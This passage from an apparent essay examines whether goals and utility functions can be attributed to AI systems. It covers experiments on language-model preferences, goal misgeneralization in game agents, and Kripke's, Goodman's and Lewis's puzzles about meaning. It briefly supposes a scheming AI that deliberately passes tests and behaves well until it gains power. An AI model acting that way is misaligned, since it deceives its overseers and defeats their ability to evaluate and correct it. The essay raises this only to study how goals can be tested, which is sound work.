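A single utility function should also be tested against other ways of predicting the same choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The models' choices were still significantly inconsistent when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately.

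Their statistical test can't rule out every version of Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model. The test assumes that random variation affects every item equally. Under that assumption, if B beats C more than half the time, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B. But a Thurstonian model can let some utilities vary more than others. If A is always worth 2, B is always worth 1, and C averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10, then A beats B every time but beats C only about 58 percent of the time. A cycle like the one with the athlete is harder to explain, because no Thurstonian model can have A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each more than half the time.

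Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may contain several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. The combined choices could then be circular, like those of a board that votes. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for three of the four tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the runaway car task. But DeepSeek-R1 also needed about four for the half-life task, which is about matters of fact, so different rankings don't necessarily represent different values.

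Other experiments disagree about how consistent the models are. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge what a person would pay for various things. If someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, $20 should compensate them for swapping the lamp for the clock. The researchers concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the models' answers, although these were judgments about someone else's preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' own choices depended on the economic content of the options and not on irrelevant features, which broadly supports treating their preferences as stable.

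*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a forum discussion, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that they valued different lives much more equally when allowed to reason before answering. If so, the utilities fitted to quick answers would poorly predict what a model would choose after reasoning.

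Predictions can also improve if we allow for mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers both a model's preferences and how its decisions fall short of them. This predicted held-out choices better than assuming that the model perfectly pursued the preferences it was supposed to have. Some of the improvement came from allowing imperfect decisions, but inferring the preferences still helped, by a smaller amount, when compared with a method that assumed the supposed preferences and also allowed imperfect decisions. Held-out data can therefore help us choose between combinations of a goal and a planner, as long as the combinations make different predictions.

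### From choices to work

Zhou and Ackerman then tested the fitted utilities in a very different situation. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcomes, judged which piece of work was better.

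If the models wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, we would expect them to work harder for those. The judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Other changes to the instructions did have an effect:

| Change to the instructions | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
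| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The appeals for effort show that the models could do better work than they did by default. The last row makes it hard to argue that they simply ignored the sponsor, because they did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. (The researchers chose these causes as ones that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and didn't take them from the models' own rankings.)

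The fitted utilities therefore predicted the models' choices between outcomes very well, but didn't predict how well they wrote essays at all. We could describe the choices without mentioning a goal, by saying that a model answers according to a certain ranking when asked to choose between two outcomes. This description predicts the choices just as well as "it wants these outcomes", and it doesn't lead us to expect better essays.

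The preferences may still affect other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier experiment in which models' preferences predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused, though results for task performance were mixed. Recommending a donation is more like choosing between outcomes than writing an incident report is, so we might expect the utilities to be more useful for predicting recommendations.

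### How much a successful prediction establishes

Even if a goal passes every test we give it, other goals will have passed too. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, in 89 percent of 102 trials. That is evidence that it was following color and not shape, but it doesn't tell us whether the agent would go for a yellow wall, or for an orange line if nothing yellow was available. We can test these possibilities one at a time, and there will always be more. (Some philosophers argue that even everything a system would ever do leaves its goals undetermined.)

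The goals that remain often predict the same behavior in the next situation, though. If we have seen an agent collect coins across hundreds of levels, "it wants coins" and "it wants coins until level 5,000" both predict that it will collect the next one. The attribution is informative about that level even if we can't say which goal is correct. It tells us much less about situations where the remaining goals predict different behavior. The schemer is a worrying example because it would deliberately pass our tests.

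Passing a test also doesn't rule out an explanation without a goal. The CoinRun agent went through the wall, as we would expect if its goal was to go as far right as possible, but also if it had just learned to press the right button and jump over whatever was in the way. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a level where the only route to the right end starts by going left.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. A rule such as "go up or right whenever possible" would often lead into a dead end, but attributing the goal of reaching the corner also lets us predict that the agent will go down or left when the route requires it.

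## Rule-following and radical interpretation

Both "it wants coins" and "it wants coins until level 5,000" fit everything an agent has done in its first few hundred levels. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about the meaning of words. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule, Saul Kripke asks in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) what makes it true that someone means one thing by a word and not another, if everything they have done with the word fits both meanings.

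### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her what 68 + 57 is, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that, by her own standards, she has made a mistake. Perhaps what she always meant by "plus" was *quus*, where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum Jones has ever done fits quus as well as plus. If she meant quus by "plus" and wants to keep using the word in the same way, she should answer 5.

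According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke considers the suggestion crazy but not logically impossible, so some fact about Jones must make it false. The sceptic lets her cite any fact, and grants that she remembers everything and knows everything about her own mind and behavior. If she still can't find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. The same question will arise tomorrow about what she means today, so it would follow that nobody ever means anything.

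Jones might answer that she learned a general rule. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret the words in any rule she states in the same way.

The sceptic's argument resembles the earlier one about utility functions. A single run of the small agent fits 2¹⁸ indicator utilities because 18 of its decision points never came up. Jones's past sums likewise fit infinitely many functions because there are infinitely many sums she has never done.

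### What Jones would have answered

A natural reply is that what Jones means depends on what she is *disposed* to do, including in cases that never came up. If someone had asked her last year for 68 + 57, she would have said 125. This disposition rules out quus as we defined it, much as learning an agent's whole policy rules out most of the 2¹⁸ utility functions.

Kripke objects that Jones's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers like these, and then we cannot tell from Jones's dispositions which function she means.

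Simon Blackburn replies that dispositions can reach further than this. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Jones is similarly disposed to give the right answer for enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian points out that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of physical object, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but it doesn't follow that she has the potential to become world champion.

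We can make up goals that differ only in cases this remote. A game-playing agent might want coins, or it might want coins except in levels with more squares than there are atoms in the observable universe. No machine could play such a level, so the difference doesn't matter for predicting what the agent will do. Kripke still has to account for the corresponding difference for Jones, because he thinks a sum has a correct answer even if she could never work it out.

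His objection from error matters more for goals. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he means plus and gets it wrong. But if he means whatever function fits his answers, then he means addition without carrying, 28 is correct, and he could never make a systematic mistake. The same problem arises if we identify a system's goal with its indicator utility. This is why, in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, Anna is a perfect chess player who wants to make exactly the moves she makes.

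One could count only the answers people give under good conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jared Warren (2020) proposes that Jones means plus if she reliably gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of situations where she is clearheaded, and so not drunk or exhausted. But she might mean some other function and be reliably wrong about it. To exclude that possibility, it seems we would have to make it one of the good conditions that she means plus, which is what we were trying to explain.

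We might give Smith two heaps of 19 beans and ask him to count them together. If he then crossed out 28 and wrote 38, most people would conclude that he had meant plus all along. But accepting a correction is also a disposition, and an easily led person might accept bad corrections as readily as good ones. We call this one good because we already think he was trying to add.

### Whether simplicity helps

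Kripke argues that we cannot answer the sceptic by preferring plus to quus on the grounds that plus is simpler. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if we already understand what would make each of them true, and the sceptic claims that nothing makes it true that Jones meant plus.

He also objects that if simplicity settled what Jones means, she could know it only by looking back over her old sums and inferring that plus best explains them. An observer might do that, but Jones just knows that 125 is the answer that fits what she meant.

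Neither objection seriously weakens simplicity as a test for goals. A robot that heads for the lit room and one that heads for it only until midnight will behave differently after midnight, so we can understand both hypotheses. Attributing a goal to the robot also doesn't require it to know that goal without evidence.

Kripke's point about what makes a hypothesis true does apply to the sign-flipped account of Anna, which matches the natural account on every move she would make. If no other fact about her could make one account true and the other false, it is pointless to ask which is simpler. The commenter who thought the two accounts describe the same person made a similar complaint.

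### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) had already raised a version of the problem that is directly about prediction. In a common form of his example, a thing is *grue* before some future time t if it is green then, and grue from t onward if it is blue then. Every emerald examined so far was green at the time and, since t hasn't arrived, also grue. If we expect emeralds to stay green, we predict that they will look the same after t, but if we expect them to stay grue, we predict that they will turn blue.

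Whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough to rule it out. Suppose we also define *bleen* as blue before t and green afterwards. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue before t and bleen afterwards".

Goodman concluded that observations alone don't determine which regularities we can *project* (extend to new cases). We also have to decide which predicates to allow. He suggested favoring predicates that people have often used in past predictions.

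Suppose a robot has been picking up green blocks all day, and t is midnight. It might want green blocks or grue ones. Suppose also that we halve a goal's probability for each bit needed to describe it. If "green" is a basic word in our language and describing the change at midnight takes 20 extra bits, green blocks are about a million times more probable as the goal. If "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words instead, the ratio reverses. Watching the robot pick up more blocks before midnight won't change the ratio in either case. Both goals will also pass any test on held-out data from before midnight, so testing on new behavior doesn't completely free us from choosing a language.

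David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) shows that any theory can be made as short as possible if we can choose its vocabulary freely. However complicated the theory is, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. The whole theory then becomes "everything is F". In the same way, we could design a programming language in which a favored explanation of someone's behavior is the single symbol "0".

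We can test whether a robot is collecting green blocks or grue ones without waiting for midnight. A robot that collects grue blocks has to switch from green to blue at midnight, so something in it must keep track of the time. We can set its clock forward and see which blocks it picks up. If it has no clock or other way to tell the time, it will go on collecting green ones. The sceptic can then suggest a change that no experiment would trigger, such as one in a year too distant for the clock to display, but this suggestion makes no difference to anything the robot could do.

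### Assigning beliefs, desires and meanings together

So far we have changed only what someone means or what a robot wants. In 1973, the philosopher Donald Davidson considered a harder case, which he called *radical interpretation*. An interpreter has to work out what a speaker of an unknown language means without first knowing what the speaker believes.

Suppose a speaker says "pluma" whenever it rains. The word might mean "it is raining", in which case the speaker is right about the weather, or "it is sunny", in which case the speaker is wrong every time. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, we can't tell what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, or what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson therefore argues in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that a theory has to interpret a speaker's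 words and specify some of the speaker's beliefs at the same time.

He compares this to a problem in decision theory. Suppose Karla would pay at most $1 for a ticket that wins her a bottle of wine if it rains. She might value the wine at $2 and think the chance of rain is 1/2, or value it at $10 and think the chance is 1/10. To find out which, we can offer her the same wine on a coin toss. If she would pay up to $5 for that, and we assume she thinks the coin is fair, then the wine is worth $10 to her and she thinks the chance of rain is 1/10. (This also assumes that she values each extra dollar equally and doesn't mind risk.) We hold one unknown fixed while we measure the other, but we had to assume something about her beliefs to get started.

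In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter much more to work with. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a person, Karl, including his whole history, what causes what inside him, and what he would do in other circumstances. The task is to work out Karl's beliefs and desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis requires, among other things, that the beliefs and desires make Karl's behavior rational. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea. In other words, we should be able to describe Karl as an expected utility maximizer.

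In his 1983 paper, Lewis proves that this requirement leaves enormous freedom in how to interpret Karl, at least in a simplified model. He represents Karl's beliefs as probabilities over possible worlds and his desires as a number for how good each world is. An interpretation *fits* if, after any evidence Karl might receive, he would do something at least as good as any alternative, given the beliefs and desires it assigns him.

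Suppose Karl gets exactly the same evidence and behaves in exactly the same way in two worlds. How well the interpretation fits then depends only on the worlds' combined probability and their average value, weighted by probability. We can therefore swap both the probabilities and the values of the two worlds without changing the fit.

For example, suppose Karl sends money to a distant village. The village might buy medicine with it, or someone there might buy poison and use it on the children. Keeping the money is worth 0 to him. Here are three interpretations of his decision:

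| | Probability of medicine | Value of medicine | Probability of poison | Value of poison | Expected value of sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind Karl | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 | 8 |
| Both exchanged | 0.1 | −10 | 0.9 | 10 | 8 |
| Only the values changed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 80 | 8 |

Karl sends the money in every row. Seeing whether a letter of thanks pleased him would not help us tell the rows apart, because the poisoner could have forged the letter. Karl has the same evidence in a world with medicine and a real letter as in a world with poison and a perfect forgery, so we can swap those two worlds instead.

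Armstrong and Mindermann got their degenerate pairs by changing the description of how a person plans, and Leike and Hutter made a foolish policy optimal by changing an agent's beliefs. Lewis shows that we can describe a person as a monster by adjusting the beliefs and desires we attribute to them together, even if we require that they plan rationally and leave their behavior unchanged.

### What charity excludes

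Davidson and Lewis both respond with a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter should interpret the speaker as reasonable. For Davidson, this means attributing to the speaker beliefs that are mostly consistent and mostly true. If the speaker says "pluma" in the rain, we assume they have noticed the rain. Amoretti and colleagues stress that Davidson considers charity a necessary part of interpretation. On his view, a creature we could never make sense of in this way would not count as having beliefs.

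Lewis thinks we should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life, including false beliefs if the person has been deceived. He prefers this to a less sophisticated principle that simply makes people right. The mouse that searches for cheese after someone has removed it scored 0 on MEG, but a charitable interpreter would say that it wants cheese and reasonably, though wrongly, expects to find it where it has always been before.

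Charity excludes the last two interpretations of Karl, unless something in his life would explain why he wants strangers poisoned. It also excludes strange desires that would lead to ordinary behavior. Lewis's example is someone who wants a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Evidence can overturn these presumptions. If Karl asked to see photographs of the poisonings and was disappointed when there weren't any, a kind interpretation would fit less easily.

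It is much less clear how to be charitable to a machine. The CoinRun agent was trained only on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end. To interpret it charitably, we would ask what someone with that history could reasonably want. This might rule out wanting coins only in even-numbered levels. But getting coins and going right both seem reasonable, and these were the two goals we needed to choose between.

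Lewis's 1974 principle also assumes that Karl shares our way of learning from experience and our most basic values. That is plausible for a person, but many people worry that AI won't share our values, and we can't reassure them with a principle that assumes it does. Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes has a similar weakness, since it depends on what we think it makes sense to care about.

### Natural properties

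Lewis argues that charity works only if some properties are better candidates than others for what people think about. He calls these *natural* properties. The perfectly natural ones, such as electric charge, are the basic respects in which things resemble each other. Other properties are more or less natural. Green is less natural than charge but more natural than grue. The more natural a property is, the more *eligible* it is as the content of a belief or desire.

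Lewis's answer to Kripke is that adding is a way of going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding isn't. In his words, quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Jones doesn't need anything in her head that specifically excludes quus, because plus is the default interpretation. She could still mean quus, but she would have to do something that made plus fit less well, such as deciding to start quadding. Similarly, an engineer could build a robot that wants grue blocks, but would have to add a clock and connect it to the part that chooses blocks.

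Things, like properties, can be more or less eligible. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. If a robot has learned to follow Bruce, we could say that it is trying to keep a fixed distance from the chunk. Bruce is the better candidate for the object of the robot's goal, because the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly at his boundary.

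Lewis's proposal also offers a way to choose a reference language for measuring simplicity, a choice Leike and Hutter left open. Lewis faces the same problem with the laws of nature, and he thinks facts about the world determine the right language. He says we should compare theories by writing each in words that refer only to perfectly natural properties. He admits that it is still hard to say what makes one formulation simpler than another, but thinks the task would be hopeless if we could use any words we liked.

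The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections to Lewis's view. Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both physical properties, such as charge, and mathematical functions, such as addition. Kripke's complaint about simplicity also applies, since considering which functions are natural is not how Jones works out what she means. We normally treat people as authorities on what they mean, and it is hard to see why we should if what they mean depends on the structure of the world. Lewis also seems to leave Jones no part in settling what her words mean.

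One could also try to drop natural properties and keep the rest of Lewis's philosophy. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) examines how to do this for his accounts of several notions, including reference.

Applying Lewis's standard to goals raises a further problem. The standard seems to favor "go right" over "get the coin", because "right" is just a direction, while a coin is a piece of metal that people use as money, which would take a very long time to define in terms of charge and mass. The CoinRun agent did usually learn to go right, but a different training method led another agent to go back for coins. Which goal a network learns probably depends more on the training method and on what is easy to compute from the pixels than on what is fundamental in physics.

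Lewis thinks that being natural is part of what makes something the content of a desire, so the correct interpretation automatically favors natural contents. He denies that he has discovered a psychological tendency to want natural things, and he isn't offering a way to predict behavior. He applies this principle to a person whose dispositions are already settled. If two interpretations agree about everything Karl would do in every situation, choosing the more natural one can't change what we expect him to do.

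If we don't yet know what the block-collecting robot would do after midnight, we need a reason to expect it to keep collecting green blocks. Naturalness might provide one if nature, or our methods of training robots, favors natural patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* lists inductive inference and mental content as separate philosophical uses of the idea. One could accept that natural properties help us predict the robot but deny that they determine what it wants, or the reverse.

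### What more evidence would settle

Some of these puzzles exist only because we have seen too little, and others would remain if we knew everything a system was disposed to do:

| Rival descriptions | Would knowing every disposition settle it? |
|---|---|
| Jones means plus, or a quus that differs from 57 upwards | Yes |
| The robot wants green blocks, or grue ones | Yes |
| The CoinRun agent wants coins, or to go right | Yes |
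| Jones means plus, or a quus that differs only for numbers too long to read | No |
| Smith adds badly, or correctly adds without carrying | No, if Kripke is right |
| Anna wants to win, or wants to lose and plans for the opposite | No |
| Karl wants to send medicine, or poison | No |

For the puzzles marked "yes", the rival goals predict different behavior somewhere, and an experiment could show which prediction is correct. But we might not be able to run the experiment. A schemer that behaves well only until it has power is different from an honest AI, but if the only way to tell them apart were to give the AI power, we would find out too late.

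For the others, the rivals make the same predictions, so someone who only wants to predict can use whichever is more convenient. This is why Kripke's argument is less of a problem for goal attributions than it might seem. He asks what makes 125 the *correct* answer, and argues that dispositions can't explain this because they concern what Jones will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. We can predict that a mouse will turn toward the cheese with probability 0.9 without saying that turning the other way would be incorrect.

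Philosophers disagree about what sort of "should" Kripke had in mind. Many have understood him to mean that Jones is obliged to answer 125 regardless of what she wants. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a conditional "should": if Jones wants to use the word as she did before, she should answer 125. Goals support the same kind of claim, such as that Anna should take the undefended queen if she wants to win.

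The problem of correctness returns as soon as we want to say that someone has made a mistake. We can predict that Smith will say 28 without deciding whether he is bad at adding, but we have to decide that before we know whether to correct him. An AI that is supposed to help people get what they want has the same problem with Anna and Karl, even if it can predict everything they will do.

One response is to deny that there are deeper facts to discover. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means plus, but tries to show that we can still legitimately say that she does. Someone could similarly hold that it is reasonable to say "the robot wants the coin" whenever saying so helps us deal with the robot. Other philosophers think meaning is a basic fact that we can't explain in terms of anything else. That might be true of people, but it gives an engineer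 no way to find out whether a particular machine has a goal.

### Interpreting a language model

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies this view to the question of whether language models only pass on what people have written, as a library does. A model sometimes makes up a name for something new. It is hard to explain what the name refers to if the model is only passing on human text, but easy if the model intended to refer to something.

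Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, argue that language models satisfy important conditions from several theories of representation. They are more tentative about whether the models' behavior is stable enough to explain by goals. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, recommends the work of Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman as a guide to applying these philosophical ideas to language models. Their 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants takes an interpretationist approach.

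Davidson's circle appears in experiments on language models. Suppose a language model in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment answered "A" or "B" to name the outcome it would like *less*. We could then reverse the sign of every utility the researchers assigned to it, and the utilities would fit its answers exactly as well. The researchers reasonably assumed that "A" meant the model preferred option A, since the question defined the letter that way and people would use it that way. But this is a charitable assumption about meaning, and the fit to the data doesn't test it.

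The same behavior can also fit different desires if we adjust the beliefs we attribute. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when good work would supposedly bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. Perhaps the models didn't want the outcome, or perhaps they wanted it but didn't believe the sponsor who promised it. Disbelief doesn't easily explain why they wrote worse when the sponsor promised something harmful. We could say that they believed only the sponsors of harmful causes, but it's hard to see why anything in their training would have made that belief reasonable. A charitable interpreter would more likely conclude that the models can rank an outcome highly in a forced choice without wanting it enough to work for it.
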